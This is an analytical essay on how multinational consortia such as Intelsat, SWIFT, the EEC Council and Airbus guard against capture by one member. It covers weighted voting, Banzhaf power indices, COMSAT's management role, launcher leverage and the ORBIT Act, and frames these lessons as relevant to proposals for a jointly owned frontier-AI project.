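# Governance Designs That Keep One Member from Controlling a Multinational Consortium

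## How one member can take over a shared organisation

A multinational consortium is an organisation that several states or firms jointly own and fund to build or run shared infrastructure. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to provide communications satellites, and European governments later founded EUMETSAT to run weather satellites. Two other groups of states formed Urenco and Eurodif to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations, and Airbus began as a partnership between aircraft makers in several European countries. Members pool their money because the system costs more than any of them wants to spend alone, or because a national system would have too few users. They seldom join as equals, and often one member brings most of the money or the only working technology. The others have to consider what that member will do once the system exists and they depend on it.

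Members of a consortium fear capture, in which one member gains the power to decide what the consortium does, or to deny its use to others, against the other members' will. A large member that persuades its partners, or gets its way because they happen to agree, has influence but has not captured the consortium. Proposals for a jointly owned project to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise the same fear.

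### The routes to control

Voting is the most visible route. Many consortia use weighted voting, in which members hold unequal numbers of votes, usually according to use, investment or contribution. A member with enough votes can pass decisions alone, and one with somewhat fewer may still be able to block them. A blocking minority is the smallest group of members that can stop a decision by refusing it, and a member that forms one by itself has a veto. A veto does not let its holder run the consortium, but it can come close to capture where the service needs regular approval to continue, since a member that can block the yearly budget can threaten everyone's access. Founders have tried to prevent control through voting with a supermajority (a required share of votes above one half, such as two-thirds), a ceiling on the largest member's votes, as at Intelsat, and a double majority, which requires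 a decision to pass two counts, for example by number of members and by their contributions.

A member can also gain control without seeking more votes, by controlling the operator, the body that runs the system day to day. Delegates from the member states meet only a few times a year, while the operator's staff write the specifications, recommend the suppliers and know what the system can do. If the operator is one member's national company, the other members vote on proposals that company drafted and rely on its engineers to tell them whether an alternative would work.

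A member that holds the secret key that authorises commands or unlocks a signal can shut the others out within hours, without a vote. Some organisations therefore divide the key among n holders and require at least k of them to act together, an arrangement called a k-of-n threshold. Control over supply works more slowly. If only one member can provide a launch rocket, a reactor fuel or an advanced chip, it can set terms by withholding the next delivery, and it keeps that power until the others find or build a substitute.

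The remaining way for a member to take control is through its territory and laws. Every headquarters, factory and control centre is in some host state and subject to its police, courts and legislature. Whatever its share of the votes, a host state can seize equipment, forbid exports or order the staff to refuse service to a particular country. A state's laws can also apply outside its borders. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in the United States.

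In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) built a general theory on cases like this one. They use "weaponized interdependence" to describe how states with authority over the central points of a network turn other countries' reliance on that network against them. Networks of money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where the others already are. A state with physical or legal control over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term more broadly as an actor's use of its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

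Farrell and Newman's financial case is closely relevant to consortia because it centres on SWIFT, a member-owned cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. American and European banks built it in the 1970s, when First National City Bank of New York was developing its own messaging system and its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. They put the headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. These choices guarded against control by one bank and, to some extent, by one financial centre. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States, provided its allies agreed, then had enough legal power to obtain information from SWIFT and have other states cut off from it. Joint ownership by the banks did not prevent this because the pressure came from governments.

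In Farrell and Newman's explanation, a state needs both control of a hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub. They find that on the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information without any ally's consent, but it had no institutions for demanding that other states be cut off from the network. Where the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned have to act together. This is the theory's best argument for spreading a consortium's facilities across countries, though it holds only if no single site can stop the whole system. Applying the theory to a consortium requires some care, because the networks that Farrell and Newman studied grew largely out of commercial decisions. Few of the people who built them were thinking about coercion, whereas the founders of a consortium can see the danger and bargain over it beforehand.

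### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

Much of that bargaining concerns votes, but a member's share of the votes can be a misleading measure of its power. A member with 49% of the votes may have no more say than a member with 1%. Voting power means how often a member's vote changes the outcome. The usual measure is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who proposed the underlying count in 1965. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the idea to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, whose work most later writers on the subject did not know.

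The calculation starts from a list of every possible coalition, that is, every set of members who might vote yes together. A coalition wins if its votes reach the quota. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If c is the number of winning coalitions to which a member is critical, then

Banzhaf index of a member = its own c ÷ the sum of c over all members.

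In an example that *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) calls famous, members A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and the quota is 51. Three coalitions can win. A and B together have 99 votes, A and C have 51, and both members are critical in each pair. All three together have 100 votes, but only A is critical, because B and C have just 50 without it, while A can reach the quota with either of them. A is therefore critical in three of the five cases, and B and C in one each, so the index gives A 60%, B 20% and C 20%. B has 48 more votes than C but no more power, because A needs only one partner and either will do.

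Small changes to the rule have a large effect on these figures. The other two members can vote in four possible ways, and the last column below gives the proportion of these in which the member's own vote decides the outcome.

| Votes of A, B, C | Quota | Banzhaf index of A, B, C | How often each vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 51 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 52 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
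| 51, 48, 1 | 51 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1, 0, 0 |

Raising the quota by one vote gives B as much power as A and leaves C with none. If the quota stays the same, moving one vote from B to A gives A full control. Negotiators who argue over vote percentages and leave the quota to the lawyers may be neglecting the more important number.

The last two columns measure different things, and Felsenthal and Machover warn against confusing them. The index is a share of a total, and the total changes with the voting rule. In their example, three members have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a decision needs three votes. If the fourth member gets a vote, each original member's share falls from a third to a quarter, but the chance that its vote decides the outcome rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because it no longer needs both of the others to agree. They also distinguish Banzhaf's measure from its main rival,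 the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954, which treats power as a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Banzhaf's measure suits the study of capture better, because capture means controlling decisions. The choice of index can change the result greatly. For the UN Security Council, the Mathematics Democracy Institute calculates that a permanent member has about ten times the power of a rotating member on the Banzhaf index and about a hundred times on the Shapley–Shubik index.

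The standard real example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of 12 out of 17. The three large states were each critical 10 times, Belgium and the Netherlands 6 times each, and Luxembourg never, which gives indices of about 24%, 14% and zero. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

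*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that a second voting rule, which textbooks often omit, gave the smallest member back some of its power. The plain 12-vote rule applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other weighted votes, the treaty also required the approval of at least four of the six states. France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but then needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Enlargement in 1973 also gave Luxembourg back some power. Its share of the votes fell from 1 in 17 to 2 in 58, but the new quota was 41 and the four largest states had only 40 votes between them, so Luxembourg could supply the missing vote.

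All these figures treat every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. Penrose defended this assumption on the grounds that representatives' future votes are hard to predict, so the real pattern is more random than it looks to the voter. His defence has some force when founders write rules for disputes decades away. But Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that the indices either ignore members' preferences or handle them badly, and that they cannot account for who controls the agenda. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on American and European elections and rejected it because close results in large electorates were rarer than the model predicts. Their data come from mass elections and provide little direct evidence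 about a council of six governments, where the objection about preferences and agendas is stronger.

In the three-member example, if C relies on A for loans and always votes with it, A commands 51 votes and decides everything, so an index of 60% badly understates its position. If B and C instead unite against A, neither side can pass anything. An index of zero is more reliable because it does not depend on how members align. Under the plain 12-vote rule, Luxembourg was not critical in any combination, so its vote could not have changed a result whatever the six governments wanted. It could still gain influence before the vote. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates that Luxembourg had as much power as Belgium or the Netherlands if the three first settled a common position by majority and then cast their five votes together.

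### Why some bodies weight votes and others do not

States accept weighted voting, even though it can leave a paying member with no power, because equal votes would disadvantage the largest contributors. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring quarrel in which rich states demand more power because they contribute more money, and poor states appeal to sovereign equality. Both sides can refuse to join. A state whose money or technology the organisation cannot do without is unlikely to let many small contributors outvote it, and small states are unlikely to join a body in which they expect to lose every vote.

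*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) sorts the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting. Unanimity protects each member best but makes action slowest. Majority voting with equal votes is faster, but the largest contributors may be outvoted. Weighted voting keeps large contributors in the organisation and gives them most of the control. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, an informal literature review, reports that among organisations founded after the Second World War, about 45% use majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The weighted group includes most international lenders, where capital contributions are an obvious basis for allocating votes, and ITER, the fusion-energy project, where the European Union has about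 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%. ITER still requires unanimity for the budget and for changes to cost sharing.

Raising the required majority reduces exploitation without eliminating it. A majority can override fewer states, but every decision takes longer because more states must agree. A higher threshold can also give the strongest member a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85% of the votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block them. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, conclude that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory in some way, and they attribute this more to the difficulty of combining efficient decisions with protection for members than to the great powers.

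Many of these bodies rarely hold formal votes, but Blake and Payton argue that the voting rules still matter. Delegates know who would win a vote, and those who would lose have little reason to force one. A record of decisions by consensus can therefore reflect either real agreement or one member's dominance.

### When a safeguard deserves the credit

The same difficulty arises in judging whether a safeguard worked. If a consortium runs for thirty years and no member captures it, its voting ceiling may have held back the strongest member. That member may also never have wanted more control, or may have been unable to take more under any rules.

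A case is evidence for even a well-drafted safeguard only if a member had both a motive and the means to take control. A member had a motive if control would have brought it something its partners would refuse, such as contracts for its own industry or the exclusion of a rival. It had the means if it had at least one of the following: enough votes or dependable allies, leverage over the operator, a site on its territory, a key, or an input that nobody else could supply.

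The next kind of evidence shows that the device was binding, meaning that it changed what the member did. The best example is a dispute in which a strong member wanted a particular result but gave it up because of the rule. A change in the rule can also help as evidence if the member's conduct changed with it. Whether the member gave up the result altogether or pursued it another way also matters, because a cap on votes may work as its drafters intended while the member still gets what it wants through the operator's contract or its own courts.

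Two rival explanations for a strong member's restraint come up most often. The member may need its partners' money, markets or political support more than it needs to win a given argument, or it may hold back because the others can leave. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that formal rights of withdrawal were more common under weighted or majority voting than under unanimity. It interprets these rights as insurance for members who expect to lose votes. When states negotiated the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, developing countries feared that weighted votes would favour the developed ones. They obtained majority voting and an exit clause.

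In the model that Daßler and colleagues set out, strong members limit their demands without being threatened because they foresee that weak members will leave if pushed too far. An exit clause or veto that no member has ever used may therefore still have restrained the strong members, so the absence of a clash is poor evidence of whether these protections work. A reviewer can instead check whether leaving was a real option. The strongest member can safely ignore another member's right to leave if that member has paid for its share of a factory, has no other supplier and would lose its investment on departure. A member that could buy the same service elsewhere may have had enough protection without any special voting rule.

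## Intelsat and the ceiling on the largest member's vote

Intelsat is a hard test of voting safeguards because the United States had a motive to control it and almost every means of doing so. In the early 1960s, American engineers led the world in communications satellites, the US government had the only Western rockets able to launch them, and Americans made more international telephone calls than anyone else. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and a system that would reach developing countries, where it hoped to extend American influence. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to find foreign partners and build a global system with them. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of COMSAT's shares, the public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

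Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargaining. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realized they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. They also insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans. In August 1964 the negotiators finished two interim agreements, the first of which was between governments. The second, the Special Agreement, was between the bodies that would pay for the satellites, most of them national telephone administrations. COMSAT signed it for the United States.

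### The interim rules of 1964

A committee of the investors governed the system. Each investor paid a fixed percentage of the costs, called its quota, and had a number of votes equal to that percentage. An investor needed a quota of at least 1.5% to have its own seat, though smaller investors could combine their quotas to reach that threshold. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the estimate for the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

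Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the Special Agreement, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%. The annex is almost certainly right, because its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100 and only the higher figure is consistent with the majority that the Americans had secured for themselves. The founders' quotas shrank in proportion as new countries joined, but newcomers could take no more than 17% of the total, so the founders would always keep at least 83% of their original quotas. For the United States, that is 0.83 × 61.0 = 50.6%, which Forethought gives as 50.5%. Starting from 60.1%, the result would be 49.9%, just short of a majority.

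With more than half the votes, COMSAT could decide ordinary questions alone. For fourteen kinds of decision it needed help. They included the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and COMSAT's own pay as manager. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points:

votes needed = 61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5.

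The other members had 39 votes between them, so nothing could pass without COMSAT. But COMSAT could not pass a major decision with only its non-European partners. Canada (3.75 votes), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) had 8.5 in total, which left COMSAT four votes short. Britain (8.4), France (6.1) and West Germany (6.1) could each supply the missing votes, as could Italy and Switzerland together (4.2).

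The negotiators also provided for deadlock. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the extra 12.5 points required fell to 8.5, the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. The lower figure applied only to the choice of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches, and only for the first satellites and the basic global network planned for 1967. On those matters a united Europe could delay the Americans for two months but could not stop them if Canada, Australia and Japan voted with them. User charges and COMSAT's pay had no such fallback.

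The Banzhaf index shows how much depended on those four points. The European members had 30.5 votes in all. If they voted together, as they had negotiated, and Canada, Australia and Japan did the same, the committee had three players, with these shares of voting power:

| Kind of decision | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major (12.5 extra points) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
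| Major, after sixty days (8.5 extra points) | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The figures are the same as in the earlier three-member example. At 12.5 points, Europe had half as many votes as the United States but just as much power.

Among the founding members, a major decision needed a European vote, but enlargement could end that requirement without any amendment to the agreement. The thresholds stayed fixed while the quotas changed as members joined. Once a single newcomer had joined, Canada, Australia and Japan no longer had the full 8.5 points. The Europeans stood to lose more. When newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European founders could together supply the 12.5 points COMSAT needed to pass major decisions against a united Europe. This was a real prospect, because the Americans expected developing countries to accept their terms without much difficulty.

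### COMSAT as member and manager

Besides its votes on the committee, COMSAT had the role of manager of the system, which the interim agreement gave it under the committee's general policies. It prepared the yearly programme and budget, recommended which type of satellite to build, operated the satellites and gave the other members the information they needed for committee work. It chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. Members paid their contributions to it in dollars. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a document from the later renegotiation, records that COMSAT also acted for Intelsat in all the standard agreements that allotted satellite capacity to users.

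The committee had some checks on COMSAT's work, but COMSAT cast 61% of the committee's votes. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, and it could set conditions on how COMSAT invited bids above $125,000. Members could inspect the accounts and nominate technicians to help assess designs, though COMSAT had to agree to the committee's selections.

The other members had even less say over the first satellite, which COMSAT had ordered before anyone signed the interim agreements. The Special Agreement exempted such existing contracts from the new purchasing rules and divided their cost among all the investors, so Europeans helped pay for a design they had no part in choosing. COMSAT had used its head start to settle an important question before the voting rules came into force, though it is hard to call this an abuse, since the Europeans knew of the contract when they signed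 and the satellite worked.

### The promised renegotiation

European governments accepted these terms partly because the terms were temporary. The interim agreement required the committee to report by January 1969 on permanent arrangements, including whether Intelsat should have an international staff. The United States then had to call a conference within three months. All the members expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give the Europeans more bargaining power in the second negotiation. According to Forethought, the American negotiators knew they had to make promises about the future to get control in the present, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They cared most about the early choices, above all the type of satellite.

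The governments aimed to have the permanent agreement in force by January 1970, but the interim rules were to continue until it took effect. Talks opened in February 1969 and ran through three conferences, a preparatory committee and a drafting group. Governments agreed the text in May 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. Meanwhile, the United States kept its majority and COMSAT stayed on as manager with no new limits. Any member that benefits from an interim arrangement has a reason to negotiate slowly, and the founders had set no date on which its advantages would automatically expire.

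The Americans could have refused the new agreement. It needed acceptance by two-thirds of the existing member states, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so the other members could not reach that figure without it. It nevertheless accepted terms that ended its majority and removed its company as manager. This is the best evidence that the promise had some force, although no rule compelled the Americans to keep it in this form. By then they had the satellites they wanted. They also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations and send traffic through the system, and a consortium its members resented would have reflected badly on them during the Cold War.

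In 1970, Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in to offset Europe, made the proposal that broke the deadlock. France had wanted a more radical change that would reduce Intelsat to coordinating three regional systems, one for the Americas, one for Europe and Africa, and one for Asia. The United States wanted to keep the ban on separate systems. The final text referred to a single global system but included a procedure for members to build others.

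### Three bodies and a 40% ceiling

The permanent treaty is the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which the United Nations (1981) published in its treaty series. The treaty divided authority among three bodies. In the Assembly of Parties, which normally met every two years, each state had one vote, and decisions on substance needed two-thirds of the states present and voting. The Assembly confirmed the chief executive, decided on amendments and could expel a member, but on most commercial matters it could only make recommendations. The investors met once a year in the Meeting of Signatories. Under article VIII, each investor had one vote and the same two-thirds rule applied, although Forethought describes the votes as weighted by use.

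The Board of Governors, which had about twenty members and up to five more for regional groups of small investors, held most of the practical power. It approved budgets and contracts, set charges and planned new satellites. Under the treaty, a Governor's votes depended on how much the investors he represented actually used the system, instead of on estimates of future traffic as before. Domestic traffic no longer earned votes unless it crossed the sea, foreign territory or an exceptional natural barrier. No Governor could cast more than 40% of the total. If an investor's use entitled it to more, the other Governors shared the excess equally, so the smallest gained most in proportion.

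Under article IX the Board had to seek unanimity. If it failed, it could pass a decision on substance in either of two ways:

- by weight, with at least four Governors in favour who held at least two-thirds of all the votes;
- by head count, with all but three of the Governors in favour, whatever votes they held.

Suppose the Board has 20 Governors, and the one representing the largest member has 40% of the votes. Passing a proposal by weight takes 66.7%, so this Governor needs another 26.7 percentage points from at least three colleagues. The other 19 Governors have only 60% between them, so without the largest member they can pass a proposal only by head count, which takes 17 votes. They can overrule the largest member even if two of them side with it, but if three do, only 16 votes remain and the proposal fails.

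The largest member could therefore block a decision with any three allies, including the three with the fewest votes, but not alone. Under the interim rules it had been able to block any decision by itself. The head-count rule took away this veto, although the ceiling usually gets the credit. A member with more than one-third of the votes can block any decision that needs two-thirds, so cutting its share from, say, 52% to 40% does not affect its power to block. A ceiling would have had to be no higher than one-third to remove the veto. The ceiling did make it harder for the United States to pass proposals, because it raised the support needed from other members from about 15 percentage points to about 27.

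The drafters also gave each Governor one vote, rather than a weighted vote, on procedural questions. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, and two-thirds of the Governors could overrule him, again with one vote each. Without these rules, a large member might have disputed whether a question was procedural whenever it expected to lose on substance.

In the long run, linking votes to use limited American voting power more than the ceiling did. American investors supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital in the early 1970s, so the ceiling did reduce the American vote when it came into force. As other countries sent more traffic, the American share fell. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin 2005) puts it at 22% in 1999, far below the ceiling and also below the third of the votes needed to block a decision under the weighted rule. This reduction required no negotiation because it followed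 from a formula the founders had agreed when the United States was by far the largest user. Had traffic developed differently, the same formula could just as easily have preserved the American lead.

### How COMSAT lost the management

The same treaty removed COMSAT as manager in stages, on fixed dates. COMSAT's new contract would end in February 1979, six years after the treaty took effect. In the meantime, the Board was to appoint a Secretary General with a small staff. He could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but not take part, and the treaty expressly denied him any supervisory role. But his office gave the members a source of information whose staff did not work for COMSAT.

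The Board then had a year to begin a study of permanent management, with reports from at least three consulting firms in different parts of the world. It had to send its recommendations to the Assembly within four years, and the Assembly had to choose a structure within five. A Director General would take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract. Intelsat now had legal personality, so it could own the satellites and sign contracts itself, and it no longer needed a member to act in its name.

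These provisions were stronger than the promise of 1964 in two respects. The contract expired on a set date even if the members had not agreed on what should follow, so COMSAT no longer gained from delay. The Assembly, where the United States had one vote among more than eighty, also made the final choice of structure. COMSAT gave up the management in 1979 as the treaty required, but by then it had run the system for about fourteen years, during which Intelsat settled its technical standards and bought its first generations of satellites. The headquarters stayed in Washington, and the Director General had to contract out technical work as far as was practicable, so COMSAT could still compete for it.

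### What American influence amounted to

The voting record offers limited evidence of how much the United States dominated Intelsat. Forethought reports that the interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously. As in other bodies that work by consensus, unanimity is compatible with both dominance and agreement.

In the early 1970s, the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money there. Under the interim agreement, the committee and COMSAT were to buy the best equipment at the best price and to spread work among members in proportion to their quotas only where bids were comparable. American manufacturers had years of government-funded research behind them and could often win on quality and price, so they might have won most of the contracts even under a neutral manager. But COMSAT judged the bids, and the other members had no independent way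 to check whether a European bid was really inferior.

Research spending is a clearer sign of pressure from the other members. COMSAT preferred to do Intelsat's research in its own laboratories, and in 1968 only 13% of the money went to outside contractors. The other members objected repeatedly, and by 1972 the share had reached 50%. The voting rules may not have been the main reason, since most of the change came while members were negotiating the permanent agreement and the Americans needed their partners' goodwill.

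The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and Intelsat adopted them. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had planned a network of satellites in lower orbits, which move across the sky and need costly tracking stations on the ground. Geostationary satellites made it cheaper for poor countries to connect, and the American military valued the simpler ground stations because it could move them. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States used its influence for a result that its partners also found useful, so the episode is little evidence of what would have happened if the design had not suited them.

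In return, the United States gave its partners a share of the profits and access to technology. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties if they used them for Intelsat's satellites. The Special Agreement's only exception was for inventions and technical information related to rockets and launching. Members' money also did not pay for rocket development. The United States therefore shared satellite technology but kept launch technology, which anyone building a rival system would have to ask it for.

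### Launchers and the Symphonie satellites

The American government soon made use of this. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive that barred agencies from giving other countries help that would significantly advance their own communications satellite systems. A foreign government that wanted assistance with satellites or launchers had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. The directive did not need an Intelsat vote, and the other members could not amend it.

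France and West Germany were the first to run into the policy. In June 1967, they agreed to build two experimental communications satellites called Symphonie, according to *SYMPHONIE A+B* by DLR, the German space agency. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* identifies improving Europe's long-term position against the United States in aerospace as a primary motive. Supporters also hoped the project would strengthen Europe's bargaining position in the Intelsat renegotiation. The two countries planned to launch the satellites on Europa II, a European rocket, but had to turn to NASA after European governments abandoned the rocket.

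According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA agreed to launch the satellites under a contract that allowed France and Germany to use them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, which ended the hope of a commercial competitor to Intelsat. The first satellite went up on an American Delta rocket on 19 December 1974, a date that ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1* confirms. Symphonie had officially been experimental from the start, so the restriction may have done more to block later commercial use than to change an existing plan.

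By then the permanent treaty had been in force for nearly two years, and its terms were more permissive than NASA's. Article XIV required a member that wanted its own international system to consult the Assembly, which would consider whether the system might interfere with Intelsat's satellites or cause Intelsat significant economic harm. The Assembly could only make recommendations. France and Germany had a procedure for setting up a commercial system, but the United States could still stop them because it controlled the rocket. The 40% ceiling and the head-count rule did not limit a refusal made outside the Board.

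American control of launchers lasted until Europe had a substitute. In July 1973 European governments decided to build the rocket that became Ariane, and historians generally agree that American launch policy influenced the decision. Ariane first flew in 1979, the same year Intelsat approved EUTELSAT, a regional satellite system for Western Europe. The American policy had delayed European competition, perhaps by several years, but it also helped create a competitor to American rockets. A member that withholds an essential supply gives its partners a reason to pay for an alternative they would otherwise consider too expensive.

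### How Congress forced the terms of privatisation

The United States had defended Intelsat's monopoly when other members wanted their own satellites, but it reversed its position in the 1980s, when American companies wanted to compete on the profitable transatlantic routes. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international systems were required in the national interest. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any such system between the United States and Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported it.

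The resolution had no effect. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, authorised the first competitor soon afterwards, and PanAmSat launched its satellite in 1988. Katkin describes the Assembly's power under article XIV as a veto that it probably could not enforce, but the treaty's wording provides only for recommendations. The members did not use even that procedure against the American plan. This was the clearest dispute in Intelsat's history between one member and all the others, and the United States got what it wanted. It did not control Intelsat's decision, but it controlled the licences for its own territory, and a transatlantic system without the United States would have had little purpose.

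PanAmSat and other competitors then complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages. It paid no national taxes, and its treaty immunities protected it from lawsuits. Some of its members also licensed satellite services in their own countries, so a competitor might need permission from one of Intelsat's owners. In 1997 Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill to turn Intelsat into a private company independent of those owners. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in 1998, but the Senate did not take it up.

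Congress returned to the matter with the ORBIT Act of 2000, which required Intelsat to privatise. Congress could not amend a treaty among more than 140 states or give orders to Intelsat's Assembly, so it acted through the FCC. It told the regulator to restrict or refuse Intelsat's access to the American market unless the organisation became a private company on terms that Congress had set. Losing that market would have hurt Intelsat more than losing any other member's. This gave the United States leverage that did not depend on its share of the votes, which was by then 22%, too few to block a decision by itself.

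While the legislation was pending, Intelsat's Board tried seriously to resist it. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, the Board announced steps to call an emergency meeting of the 143 members and to convene an arbitration tribunal on whether the bill violated American obligations. If it did and the government did not correct the violation, the United States might be expelled. The Board also told its managers to look for a place outside the United States to base the future company. Intelsat's Director General, Conny Kullman, noted that the State and Commerce Departments and the FCC also had strong reservations about the bill. The threat of expulsion was not very credible, because Intelsat would have lost the same market that Congress was threatening to close. The American agencies' reservations also made little difference. Other governments had dealt with diplomats and regulators for decades,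 but the decisive move came from Congress, which took no part in Intelsat's meetings.

There is a strong case that competition would have ended the consortium anyway. Katkin counts more than 200 commercial geosynchronous satellites in orbit by 1999, of which Intelsat owned 17. Optical-fibre cables had also taken over much of the telephone traffic. In 1996, on routes between the United States and countries other than Canada and Mexico, cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites and six times as much private-line traffic. Intelsat was badly equipped to respond. Its Director General told Congress in 1998 that it had to serve every part of the world, charge without discrimination and reach decisions by consensus among 143 members, and that it could not sell directly to final customers. Forethought adds that when competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich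 countries, its uniform pricing meant it had to cut them in poor countries too. Many members had come to favour privatisation. In 1998 they transferred five satellites to a new private company, New Skies, and the Board was already preparing to privatise the rest when it protested against the American bill.

Competition therefore explains Intelsat's privatization better than the ORBIT Act does. The Act better explains the terms, especially how independent the new company had to be of the old members, and the pressure to finish quickly. The two explanations also overlap. Fibre would have taken Intelsat's telephone traffic whatever the United States did about satellites, but rival satellites arrived on the Atlantic routes when they did because the United States licensed them over the objections of all the other members. A consortium that depends on a monopoly is vulnerable to any member that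 can end the monopoly on its own territory.

Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private successor in July 2001, and private investors bought the fleet for $5 billion in 2005. The member states kept a small treaty organisation to ensure that the company kept serving poor countries, but the organisation has no satellites and relies on contracts and legal obligations. The system also came under American law, including American trade policy. Katkin thought it unlikely that Washington could use the system to cut a country off, because American law protected global service and American trade commitments would make that law hard to change. Those protections depend largely on the United States continuing to observe them, whereas before 2001 the other members at least had votes. SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, has owned Intelsat since July 2025.

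## Airbus and the balance between France and Germany

Some proposals for a joint AI project take Airbus as their model. Unlike Intelsat, which had one member far stronger than the rest, Airbus began with two partners of about equal weight. France and West Germany each wanted to keep the other from running the company. Their main safeguard was parity, which meant equal shares, top jobs divided by nationality, and factories in both countries.

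### The partnership of 1970 to 2000

French and German manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970 to build the A300, a wide-body airliner that neither country's industry could afford to develop alone. Aérospatiale, which the French state owned, and Deutsche Airbus, which German manufacturers had set up, each took half. CASA of Spain joined soon afterwards and British Aerospace in 1979. The French and German shares fell by equal amounts each time and have stayed equal or nearly equal since.

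| Holdings in per cent | France | Germany | Spain | Britain | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus Industrie, 1970 | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Airbus Industrie, after CASA joined | 47.9 | 47.9 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Airbus Industrie, from 1979 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 4.2 | 20 | – |
| EADS, 2012, with the firms acting for each country | 22.35 | 22.35 | 5.45 | – | 49.85 |
| Airbus, end of 2025 | 11 | 11 | 4 | – | 74 |

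Airbus Industrie was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French type of partnership whose members remain separate companies and are each liable for all its debts. Under French law, the members decide unanimously unless their contract provides otherwise. The Airbus partners made the largest decisions, above all whether to launch a new aircraft, by agreement. This mattered most to Spain, whose company, CASA, held only 4.2% of the shares. Under a simple majority of shares, CASA's vote would never have changed a result, because any two of the French, German and British partners together held at least 57.9%. When a decision needed everyone's consent, CASA had the same power to block it as France's Aérospatiale. Each government also decided for itself whether to lend its own manufacturer money for a new model, which gave it influence that did not depend on the partnership's rules.

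The partners divided the work by country. The French built the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, the Germans built most of the fuselage, the British made the wings, and the Spanish made the horizontal tail. Over time each became the specialist in its own part, and none of them could build an Airbus without the others. Final assembly was the most visible prize, and Germany pressed for a share of it until Hamburg began assembling the A321 in the early 1990s. Adding a second assembly site cost more than enlarging the one in Toulouse would have.

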